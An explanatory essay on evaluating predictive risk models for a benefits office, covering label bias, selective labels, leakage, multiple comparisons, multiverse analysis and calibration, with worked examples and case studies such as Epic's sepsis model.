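Even a well-chosen target has to be recorded, usually by someone who is doing another job at the time. Police officers record arrests where they patrol, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that they tend to patrol poorer neighbourhoods. It also notes that medical records lack diagnoses for people who received poor care or could not get any. Uneven recording can affect which variables predict the target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they indicate that a patient sees doctors often, and patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis.

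An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the vendor's records hold 10,000 past claims from a northern district and 10,000 from a southern one, and 2% of the claims in each district are wrongful. The northern branch investigates 10% of its claims and the southern branch 2%, both choosing at random, and investigators always reach the right answer. The computer system has no entry for "never investigated", so it stores every uninvestigated claim as clean. On average, the records will look like this.

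| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful claims | 200 | 200 |
| Claims investigated | 1,000 | 200 |
| Claims recorded as wrongful | 20 | 4 |
| Recorded rate | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Wrongful share of investigated claims | 2% | 2% |

A model fitted to these labels will rate northern claims as five times as risky as southern ones, although the true risk is the same. The vendor then tests the model on records held back from the fitting. The same two branches produced those records in the same way, so they too contain about five recorded wrongful claims from the north for every one from the south. The model's predictions of 0.2% for the north and 0.04% for the south fit them almost perfectly. A model that correctly gave every claim a 2% risk would do much worse in the test, because it would predict ten times as many wrongful claims as were recorded in the north and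 fifty times as many in the south.

A test of ranking would also favour the wrong model. On the ranking measure used for the face classifier, ranking every northern claim above every southern one scores about 0.67 against the records but 0.5, no better than chance, against the truth. Collecting more records of the same sort would only make the estimate of the false difference more precise.

The records miss 90% of the wrongful claims in the north and 98% of those in the south, and the model reproduces that difference as if it were a difference between claimants. The labels still look excellent by ordinary standards, because every claim recorded as wrongful is wrongful and 98% of the claims recorded as clean are clean.

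*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found that missed cases did similar harm in real data. An AI system had labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and an analysis using its labels estimated the effect of remote status at 0.086, when the true figure was 0.150. Correcting the postings wrongly labelled remote moved the estimate slightly further from the truth, to 0.077, while correcting the remote postings the AI had missed moved it to 0.153. About two thirds of the bias came from which postings the AI missed, and one third from how many. So it is not enough for a vendor to confirm its positive labels; somebody also needs to examine a random sample of the cases labelled negative.

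The bottom row of the table reveals the fault in the invented records, but the office can calculate that row only if the vendor knows which claims someone investigated. If the vendor doesn't know, its data mixes claims that were investigated and found clean with claims nobody examined, and modelling cannot separate them. Even with that information, the small number of investigations is a problem, because chance alone could easily produce anything from one to eight wrongful claims among 200 southern investigations.

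Acting on the model would make the records worse. If the office moved all 1,200 investigations to the north, it would expect to find 24 wrongful claims there and none in the south. Next year's data would seem to confirm that southern claimants are honest.

### Who is missing, and who chose the people who are there?

The two branches investigated at random, but real investigators follow their suspicions, and lenders and doctors also choose whom to lend to or test. Researchers call the problem "selective labels" when a past decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it for machine learning in 2017, and Wang and colleagues found it in several of the eight systems they examined. Upstart has repayment data only for people who got a loan. HireVue, which scores job applicants, trains its models on people whom employers have already hired. The Allegheny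 tool uses records of public services, so it has little information about families who can pay for private ones.

A model trained only on people the decision-maker has already accepted can be badly wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the decision-maker sees outcomes for only one kind of applicant, and all of those outcomes are good. The model that best fits them is the most extreme one the set-up allows, and it can be arbitrarily far from the right one. Fairness checks limited to accepted people can also mislead. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can pass such a check by accepting similarly qualified people from two groups while the groups as a whole remain unequally qualified.

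Selection can even reverse a prediction. Suppose 1,000 patients have a normal electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but 50 of them have heart disease that the ECG does not show. Because of chest pain or blood results, doctors send 40 of these 50 for an invasive test, along with 38 of the 950 healthy patients. Among the 78 tested patients, 51% have the disease, compared with about 1% of the 922 untested ones. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 150 of them have the disease. Doctors test nearly all of this group, without selecting by other signs of disease, so the rate is 15% among both the tested and the untested. A model that uses only ECGs and is trained only on tested patients will predict a higher risk of heart disease for patients with normal ECGs than for those with abnormal ones, although the opposite is true among untested patients.

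Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in hospital data. They trained three ECG models on emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the arteries, to predict who would then receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterised patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on the ranking measure. The researchers then checked the models' predictions for untested patients against deaths and other serious cardiac events over the next 30 days. The models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance.

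The choice of target made a large difference. Schubert and colleagues trained further models on Chinese patients and applied them to the same untested Americans. One was trained to recognise heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which often show on an ECG, and it scored 0.709. Another was trained to recognise unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal. It scored 0.310, and 34.3% of the patients it rated safest had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of those it rated most at risk. A model trained on a broad target that included both conditions scored 0.517, about as good as guessing.

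These results do not measure exactly how much performance the models lost, because the outcome used for untested patients differed from the one used for tested patients, and serious events can happen for reasons other than missed disease. But the blocked-artery model ranked the same patients well on the same outcome, so the failures were not just due to ECGs containing too little information. In simulations, the reversal appeared only when doctors tested selectively and the model could not detect many cases. Reweighting the tested patients to resemble the untested ones did not prevent the reversal unless the weights used the information that the doctors had and the model lacked.

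If somebody selected all the held-out cases on which a vendor tested its model, the results do not show how the model performs on people who were not selected. A vendor can give a better answer by describing how people came to be in the data and reporting results for some who would not normally have been included. To get such results, an office can investigate a random sample of claims, and a lender could accept a few applicants it would usually refuse. Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment makes it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. It applies standard measures to the certain cases and uses experts' best guesses for the others. Those guesses could be wrong, but leaving out the uncertain patients would give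 a misleading picture of how the model performs.

### What happened to missing values?

A person's record may be missing half of its details. The developer can drop such records, fill each gap with a typical value, or treat the blank itself as information. Dropping them removes the kind of people whose records tend to be incomplete. Filling the gaps makes unusual people look ordinary. Treating blanks as information works if the reasons for them stay the same, but if staff complete a field only once they suspect something, the model learns from their suspicion, which is a form of leakage.

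Gaps in data are rarely spread evenly across groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review, describes a study by Juhn and colleagues of models that predicted asthma in children. Relevant records were missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off ones. The models' error rate, averaged over children with and without asthma, was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter, partly because of the missing records. The review also describes a model of social risk that worked about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, so unequal performance is not inevitable.

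The system in the invented districts also mishandled missing values, recording 18,800 unknown outcomes as "clean". A good vendor can show how many values are missing in each field and for which groups, why they are missing, and how well the model does on incomplete records. A vendor who says "the software handles that automatically" has accepted somebody else's choice without examining it.

### Have conditions changed?

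Data describe the place and time they came from, so a tool built on them may work badly elsewhere or later. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about release before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Yet according to Wang and colleagues, the rate of violent reoffending in some places that use it is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data. The thresholds for detention are badly off in those places, so courts there detain too many people. A vendor asked about changed conditions does not answer the question by citing the size of its dataset.

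Vendors' performance figures may not hold in a new setting either. Epic, a large health technology company, advertised scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking measure for a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside study in 2021 found 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

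It can be hard to tell whether the world has changed or only the way it is recorded. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that hidden labels can look like a real shift in how outcomes relate to people's characteristics. If the southern branch in the invented example started investigating 10% of its claims, its recorded rate would rise fivefold without any change in its claimants. A cut in investigations could hide a real increase in wrongful claims. The office should therefore ask for the dates of the data, the number of investigations each year, a list of rule changes since the data was collected, and results from a recent period in its own area. A datasheet, which describes how a dataset was created, is the natural place to record these answers.

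### Are these faults reasons to give up on prediction?

Wang and colleagues think that problems like these count against predictive optimization as a whole. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight consequential ones in detail. Two of their seven objections are about targets and data. The first is that the target never quite matches the construct, so predicting the target accurately is not the same as predicting what matters. Social scientists have the same problem, but they mostly study groups, whereas here the error affects an individual. The second is that training data rarely match the setting in which people use the model. When selection causes the mismatch, nobody can measure the model's performance properly.

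Wang and colleagues argue that technical fixes cannot remove these faults. In their 2023 draft, they conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and decision-makers must justify each use, and critics need not prove harm each time. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they replace that phrase with the claim that such systems "fail on [their] own terms", which are accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

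One reply is that a mismatch can be small. Every target is a proxy, but developers can clearly choose better or worse ones. Replacing cost with chronic conditions, for example, nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. Wang and colleagues could answer that chronic conditions are a proxy too, because the programme was meant to help those who would benefit most, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones whom extra nursing helps. That is true, and it is a reason to examine each target more closely, but it doesn't show that no target is good enough.

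Defenders of prediction also point out that the alternatives have hidden targets. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses work by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities put veterans ahead of households with severe rent burdens and rarely explained why. People who build a model have to state its target, which lets others object to it. Obermeyer and colleagues could prove their case because the target was a column in a dataset. Wang and colleagues accept that formal rules can make discrimination easier to see. They reply that officials could also test hand-written rules, that simple formulas often predict about as accurately as machine learning, and that a single target cannot capture a decision with several purposes.

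The record of systems in use is mixed. Liu and colleagues, four of whom wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-guided advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect. The Georgia trial tested the advising and the data together, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed, but it does show that such a programme can help people even when the prediction target is imperfect. Liu and colleagues say that such systems should be compared with what the organisation would otherwise do, such as following fixed priority categories or leaving the decision to staff.

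Some decisions may not require predicting individual outcomes. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes how Shirali and colleagues used a mathematical model to compare giving aid to individuals chosen by prediction with giving it to whole units, such as neighbourhoods. Choosing individuals did better only when inequality between the units was low and the budget was high.

The eight case studies are not enough to judge every predictive system. Wang and colleagues chose them for their severity and reach, and for one of them, the life insurance tool Velogica, the evidence on all seven objections is partial or circumstantial. They plausibly attribute such gaps partly to companies' secrecy, but missing evidence does not show that a tool is flawed.

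Their case for shifting the burden of proof is stronger, and it doesn't depend on every system failing. They would demand more justification when a decision imposes a burden, when the consequences are severe and when people cannot go elsewhere. A benefits office's decision to suspend payments meets all three conditions. The office should expect the vendor to show which past claims investigators examined and how they chose them. Without that information, the office cannot tell whether a high score reflects what claimants did or which claims investigators chose to examine, and it should not suspend anyone's payments because of a high score.

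## Questions about how the model was fitted and chosen

Suppose the vendor shows the office which past claims investigators examined and how they chose them, and the office is satisfied. The vendor's main figure, that the score catches half of all wrongful claims, also depends on how its developers built the model from those records. They made dozens of choices. Most are individually defensible, but each can change the result, and the developers often saw the result before settling on a choice.

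### The choices developers make

| Choice | What the vendor might have done | What the office should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | Dropped claims that lasted less than a month | Which claims did you leave out, and will the score apply to claims like them? |
| Features | Kept 40 of 300 fields | Will the office have every one of these fields at the moment it scores a claim? |
| Data split | Held back a random 30% of records | Can the same claimant or household appear on both sides? |
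| Algorithm | Compared logistic regression with a random forest | Which algorithms did you try, and how much better was the winner than the simplest? |
| Tuning | Tried 200 combinations of settings | On which data did you compare them? |
| Metric | Reported recall among the top 5% of scores | Did you pick this measure before you saw the results? |
| Random seed | Fitted the model once, with one seed | How much do the results vary between seeds? |
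| Stopping point | Stopped when a model met the contract's target | What made you stop? |

Logistic regression estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the features, and a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. A random seed is the starting number a computer uses to make random choices, such as which records go into the test data. If changing the seed changes the result a lot, the reported figure is partly due to chance.

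*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) warns that even the choice of how to remove extreme values or split the data can substantially change reported performance. Developers may also try far more alternatives than a test report mentions. In *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026), an automated tool built 514 pipelines (complete sequences of data preparation and modelling) for a single dataset. The best pipeline was 50% accurate, and the best that did not use decision trees was 44% accurate.

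People try alternative analyses, and leave them out, for various reasons. *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (Liu, Althoff and Heer, 2019) reports interviews with researchers about their analyses in nine published studies. In 45% of the instances where these researchers ran an alternative, they wanted a more desirable result, and in 30% their plan had failed. In only 9% were they systematically comparing all the reasonable options. They left out some results because they thought the analysis was wrong, and others because a co-author overruled them or the result did not fit their story. Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they show that a missing alternative is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty.

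The office cannot examine every choice, so it should concentrate on how many alternatives the developers tried, what they decided before they saw any results, and whether the test data influenced any of their choices.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model gets information during development that it would not have in real use, which makes it look better in testing than it will be in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

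Four types of data leakage occur when developers fail to keep the training and test data apart. They may have no test data. They may prepare both sets together, for example by filling gaps in the training records with averages that include the test records. They may use all the data to decide which features to keep. Or the dataset may contain duplicates, so the same record appears in both sets.

A fifth type is the illegitimate feature, which reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. The benefits office might record the date it suspended a payment in a field that staff fill in only after an investigator has found something. That field would be extremely useful for prediction in old records but blank for every new claim. The vendor's data scientists may see only a column name,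 so somebody who knows how the office works needs to check the list of features.

The other three types arise when the test cases differ from the cases that the developers make claims about. The test data may be older than the training data, so that the model predicts the past from the future. The training and test sets may contain the same people, as in a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but put different images from the same patient in both sets. Finally, the test data may be unrepresentative, as in an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Earlier writers did not count unrepresentative test data as leakage, and strictly speaking no information leaks, but it also inflates the results.

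Leakage has affected tools in public use. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the American child welfare model that predicts foster care placement, had two such errors, which its developers reported. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) explains that a referral about several children creates a separate record for each child, and that the team had held back a random 30% of the records for testing. Siblings from one referral could therefore end up on both sides of the split. Because siblings tend to have the same outcome, the test partly measured how well the model recognised families in its training data. The team had also used the full dataset, with more than 800 variables, to pick the model's 71 features before splitting the records.

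The team then split the data again so that no child or referral appeared in both the training and test data, and built a copy of the model, selecting features using only the training data. The copy scored 0.74 on the ranking measure. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the earlier estimates were too optimistic, but that finding the errors sooner would not have changed whether or how the county used the tool. They may be right, but the county adopted the tool based on figures that were too high.

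Outsiders often cannot find out how much damage leakage has done. In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) audited Decision Support, a Danish model of the risk that a child will suffer maltreatment. Its developers standardised the features (rescaled them by their average and spread) before splitting the data. Hansen and colleagues treat this as leakage and cite research in which similar flaws changed the ranking measure by up to 0.35. In this case the effect was probably tiny, since the averages for all roughly 120,000 notifications would barely differ from those for the 70% in the training data. It would be more worrying if notifications about the same child fell on both sides of the split, as happened in Allegheny. The developers declined to share their code or evaluation results, so the auditors could not establish how well the model worked.

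In their 2023 survey, Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews from 17 scientific fields that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Almost a quarter of them came from one review in law, which found faults in 156 of 171 papers. These totals show that leakage is widespread, but they do not measure how often it occurs, because the list includes only fields in which somebody looked for errors and reported them. Leakage has also affected papers in prestigious journals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

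Kapoor and Narayanan also checked how correcting the errors changed published results. They found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had separate test data and complete shared code and data. The four papers with leakage were also the only four to claim that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression. One team had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and one had used features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead on the ranking measure fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

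According to Princeton University, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. A vendor's test report is usually much shorter than a paper. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that developers fill in a "model info sheet" of 21 questions, in which they argue that the training and test data were separate, that every feature was legitimate and that the test cases were the right ones. They found that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil war papers. But a developer can fill it in wrongly, and nobody can check the answers without the code and data. An office could ask for the sheet as part of the contract and have an expert check it against the code.

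### The best of twenty

Even without leakage, developers who compare enough alternatives will find one that looks better than it is. For example, a statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. If an analyst runs twenty independent tests of this kind, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

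Real analyses of one dataset are not independent, because they share most of their data. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, measured how much this overlap reduces the risk of a false positive. They listed 48 reasonable ways to analyse whether the level of oxygen in patients' blood during brain surgery affects complications afterwards. The analyses differed in matters such as how to handle missing values and whether to average oxygen readings by mean or median. The researchers then replaced the real complications with random ones, so that any link was an accident, and ran all 48 analyses on 1,000 such datasets. At least one analysis gave a false positive in about 70% of datasets with 100 patients and in 76% of those with 3,000. Independent tests would have done so 91% of the time, so the overlap reduced the risk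 but still left it far too high.

Performance figures have the same problem. Suppose developers compare twenty models on 500 test cases, and every model would get 70% of cases right in the long run. A model's score will typically miss its true accuracy by about 2 percentage points, because √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) is 0.0205. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will on average be 1.87 times this amount above the truth, or 3.8 points, so the top model will score close to 74% although it is no better than the others.

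In practice, the models will make many of the same mistakes. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) works out the case where the errors of every pair of models have the same correlation, ρ. The expected gain from picking the winner is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because an easy set of test cases raises every score together and so adds nothing to the gain from choosing between the models. For the twenty models, this gives the following figures.

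| Correlation between errors | Average gain by luck | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 points | 73.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 points | 72.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.7 points | 71.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 points | 70.9% |

So the number of alternatives is a poor guide unless the office also knows how different they were. Two hundred slight variations on one model may leave less room for luck than ten very different models. The gain from luck also grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 514 independent candidates, as many as the automated tool built, the best score would be about 76%.

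The number of test cases matters more, and recall depends only on the wrongful claims among them. If the vendor compared its twenty models on 2,000 claims, about 40 of which were wrongful, each model's measured recall would typically be off by 8 points. If all twenty models actually caught half of the wrongful claims, and their errors were independent, the best would appear to catch about 65%. Kapoor and Narayanan found a civil war study whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's reported score on the ranking measure was 0.85, but the data were compatible with any score from 0.66 to 0.95.

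Developers who stop as soon as they reach a target have the same advantage. If the office's contract required 73% accuracy on the 500 cases, at least one of twenty independent models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, would pass by luck nearly four times in five.

If a vendor replies that it got similar figures in several other agencies, that agreement may not be reassuring. In an example from Biau, the true value is 0 and each study has 100 observations. When the analysis is chosen in advance, the results average 0 and typically vary by 0.1. When each study instead searches 2,981 independent analyses and reports the largest result, the reported results average 0.354 and vary by only 0.033. These studies are all wrong and almost never select the same analysis, yet they agree more closely than studies that chose their analysis in advance. The example is deliberately extreme, since real analyses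 overlap, but it shows why the office should ask whether the vendor used the same fixed model in every agency or searched for the best result again in each one.

### Forking paths

An analyst who runs only one analysis can have a similar problem. Suppose a developer notices that very short claims look erratic and drops them. In a different sample, the short claims might have looked fine and the long ones strange, and the developer would have dropped the long ones instead. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this a "garden of forking paths". It can happen even when nobody is looking for a good result. Each choice seems natural given the data, but the final figure depends on many choices that could have been different.

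Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues measured the effect in a study published in 2018, in which they gave 29 teams the same dataset and asked them whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant difference and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and the peer-rated quality of their analyses did not explain why their results differed.

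In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a larger experiment, in which 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The choices that the organisers could identify in each team's work explained less than 5% of this variation. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues later traced most of it to interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on the others (described in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026).

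These two questions do not appear to be exceptions. Rewolinski and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Balazs Aczel and colleagues in which independent analysts re-examined 100 published social science findings, with at least five analysts for each. Only 34% of the new analyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found either no effect or the opposite effect.

These studies estimated effects, and nobody can look up the true effect afterwards to see which team was right. Predictions can be checked against what happens, so if 29 teams built 29 risk scores, the office could try them all on new claims and keep the best. Forking paths in building a model are therefore fairly harmless as long as the final test is sound. But the test also has forking paths, because somebody has to decide which cases to include, how to group people and which measure to report.

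### Multiverse analysis

In a multiverse analysis, analysts list the defensible options for each choice, run the analysis under every combination and report all the results. Psychologists introduced the method, and *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it to machine learning. In its example, a model predicts which Americans under 65 with low incomes have public health insurance. The researchers identified nine choices in building the model, including which features to exclude, how to group ages and where to put the threshold. Each choice had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations.

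Simson and colleagues then considered three choices in evaluating a finished model: whether to compare minority groups separately or together, whether to leave out small groups, and which of seven populations to test on, such as one city or everyone except non-citizens. Together, these choices give 28 ways to evaluate the same model. They measured unfairness as the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in recall and the other in false positive rate. They found that the same model's result could vary greatly depending on how they evaluated it. They call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking".

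An invented example shows how combining groups can hide a gap in error rates. Suppose the benefits score wrongly flags 4% of the majority's proper claims, 4% of one minority's and 14% of another's, and that recall is equal for all three groups. The first minority has 900 proper claims and the second has 100. When the groups are evaluated separately, the second minority's rate is 10 points higher than the majority's. When the two minorities are combined, they have 50 false positives among 1,000 proper claims, a rate of 5%, which is one point higher than the majority's. Both figures are correct, so the office should ask for the results by group before the vendor combines them.

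*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applied the method to a 2025 study by Birkenmaier and Lechner, who had compared several ways of measuring text by machine and used only the best-scoring one in their statistical analysis. The new analysis included every algorithm and also varied other choices, such as how the text was prepared and which statistical method was used, for a total of 960 combinations.

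The office can tell from a wide spread of results that something is fragile, but not what is causing it. Analysts often look for the cause by fitting a simple model that gives each choice a separate effect. Rewolinski and colleagues show that such models can fit the results badly. Suppose the vendor reports the following recall under two choices.

| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
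| Incomplete records dropped | 50% | 60% |
| Gaps filled in | 50% | 40% |

Switching the algorithm always moves recall by 10 points, up or down depending on what the vendor did about missing values, but the averages hide this because both algorithms average 50%. Rewolinski and colleagues' method, DECIDE, compares analyses that are identical except for one choice, measures the spread of their results, and summarises those spreads. The spreads are 10 and 10 for the algorithm, and 0 and 20 for missing values. The two choices matter equally on average, but an office worried about the worst case should look first at the missing values.

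The main weakness of multiverse analysis is that somebody has to decide which options are defensible. A vendor could leave out options that make its model look bad, or a critic could add indefensible ones to make it look unstable. The share of analyses that reach a conclusion is also not the probability that the conclusion is true. In an example from Mandl and colleagues, 99 unsuitable analyses miss an effect that one good analysis finds. An office could pick the five or six choices that its own staff find most questionable and ask the vendor for the range of precision and recall across them, without needing 61,440 results.

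### Which safeguards work?

Test data that developers have not used is the best protection against being misled by a model that won by luck. Biau proves that the luck involved in selecting an analysis does not carry over to the reported figure if that figure comes from a fresh, independent sample. On 500 new cases, the winner of the twenty models would score 70% on average. The protection weakens if developers see the result, adjust the model and test it again on the same cases. The safest arrangement is for the office to withhold recently investigated claims from the vendor, accept one final model and run the test itself. This leaves less data for fitting the model, and the result will still be imprecise, since a 70% model could easily score anywhere from 66% to 74% on 500 cases. The test also does not correct for wrong labels.

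Preregistration means publishing or depositing an analysis plan before seeing the results. It is standard for clinical trials, but Mandl and colleagues note that even trial plans may be too vague to rule out selective reporting, and that exploratory work is harder still to plan. A vendor could hardly specify its final model in advance, but it could specify the test, including the cases, exclusions, measures, threshold and the result that would count as failure. This modest requirement would prevent most of the fairness hacking that Simson and colleagues describe. The office should keep its own copy of the dated plan and compare it with the report.

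When no fresh data are available, analysts can adjust a result for the number of analyses they ran. Statisticians express the strength of a result as a p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no effect. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 48 analyses a p-value must be below about 0.1%. This is too strict when the analyses overlap, and analysts miss real effects.

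Mandl and colleagues recommend the minP method. The analyst shuffles the outcomes between patients, which destroys any real link, then runs all 48 analyses on the shuffled data and notes the smallest p-value. After 1,000 shuffles, the adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a value at least as small as the one in the real data. In their simulations, this kept false positives at about 5%. As an illustration, they cite a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having boys, with a p-value of 0.0034. The researchers had examined many foods, and when critics shuffled the data, a p-value that small turned up 28% of the time. Shuffling does not suit every analysis, and the adjustment covers only the analyses that have been disclosed.

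A record of discarded alternatives is useful whatever else the office does. Biau recommends keeping the analyses that developers considered along with the final result. The office cannot correct an inflated figure from this record alone, because the correction also depends on how similar the alternatives were. But it can check a statement such as "we tried about 200 models and compared them on the validation data", which it cannot do if the developer writes only "we used industry-standard methods".

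### Room to explore

Developers find good models by exploring alternatives. After correcting its errors, the Allegheny team tried several new methods, and the best raised the score on the ranking measure from 0.74 to 0.80. The team compared only five models on 14,417 test records, so luck in choosing the best model probably accounts for no more than about 0.01 of that improvement. If the team had committed in advance to its first model, the county would have had a worse tool.

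*Multi-Model Probabilistic Programming* (Bernstein, 2022) quotes the psychologists Wigboldus and Dotsch, who argue that exploration is questionable only when it goes unreported. The paper proposes software that represents the alternative models as a network, linking any two that differ by one decision. An auditor could then check whether a conclusion also holds for the chosen model's neighbours. This suits developers better than a fixed plan, because they can explore freely as long as others can see what they tried.

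Reporting takes effort, and some developers will not have kept records. Bernstein cites two surveys which found that data scientists do not typically manage exploratory work with version control, which is software that saves successive versions of code. So a vendor that says it does not know how many models it tried may be telling the truth. In that case, the office should disregard the vendor's performance figures and rely on its own test.

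The office cannot use old records for that test if the model may contain an illegitimate feature. A date of suspension reveals the outcome in the office's past claims just as it did in the vendor's. The office should score new claims as they arrive, hide the scores from investigators, and later compare the scores with what the investigators found in both high-scoring and low-scoring claims. This takes months and requires the office to investigate some people it would otherwise have left alone, but no claimant loses money because of a score that nobody has properly tested yet.

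## Questions about the finished model

Once the vendor has settled on a model, the office can test it directly and no longer has to rely on the vendor's description.

### Does it work on this office's cases?

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic advertised a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking measure. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent score of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores in tests elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

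In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis of its sepsis prediction tool was not wrong but relied on billing codes to identify sepsis, which the team thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on the prescription can score well without giving the doctor any new information.

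Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. On the ranking measure, the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. But the new version's results still differed a lot between hospitals.

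| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Ranking measure | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases the researchers counted. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. Those patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of the total.

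A benefits office could get a similar surprise. Suppose a second office also has 20,000 claims, but only 1% are wrongful. The score still catches half of the wrongful claims and wrongly flags about 4% of the proper ones. It now flags 100 wrongful claims and 808 proper ones, so its precision is 11% instead of 20%. The vendor's report, though accurate about the first office, would be misleading about the second.

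### Are its probabilities right?

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 20% of the claims it scores at 20% risk should turn out to be wrongful. To check this, the office can group investigated claims into score bands and compare the average score in each band with the share of claims in that band that were wrongful.

The ranking measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot reveal poor calibration. It would stay the same if the vendor halved every score. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, warn that a model that ranks patients well can still give doctors survival probabilities that are far too optimistic or pessimistic.

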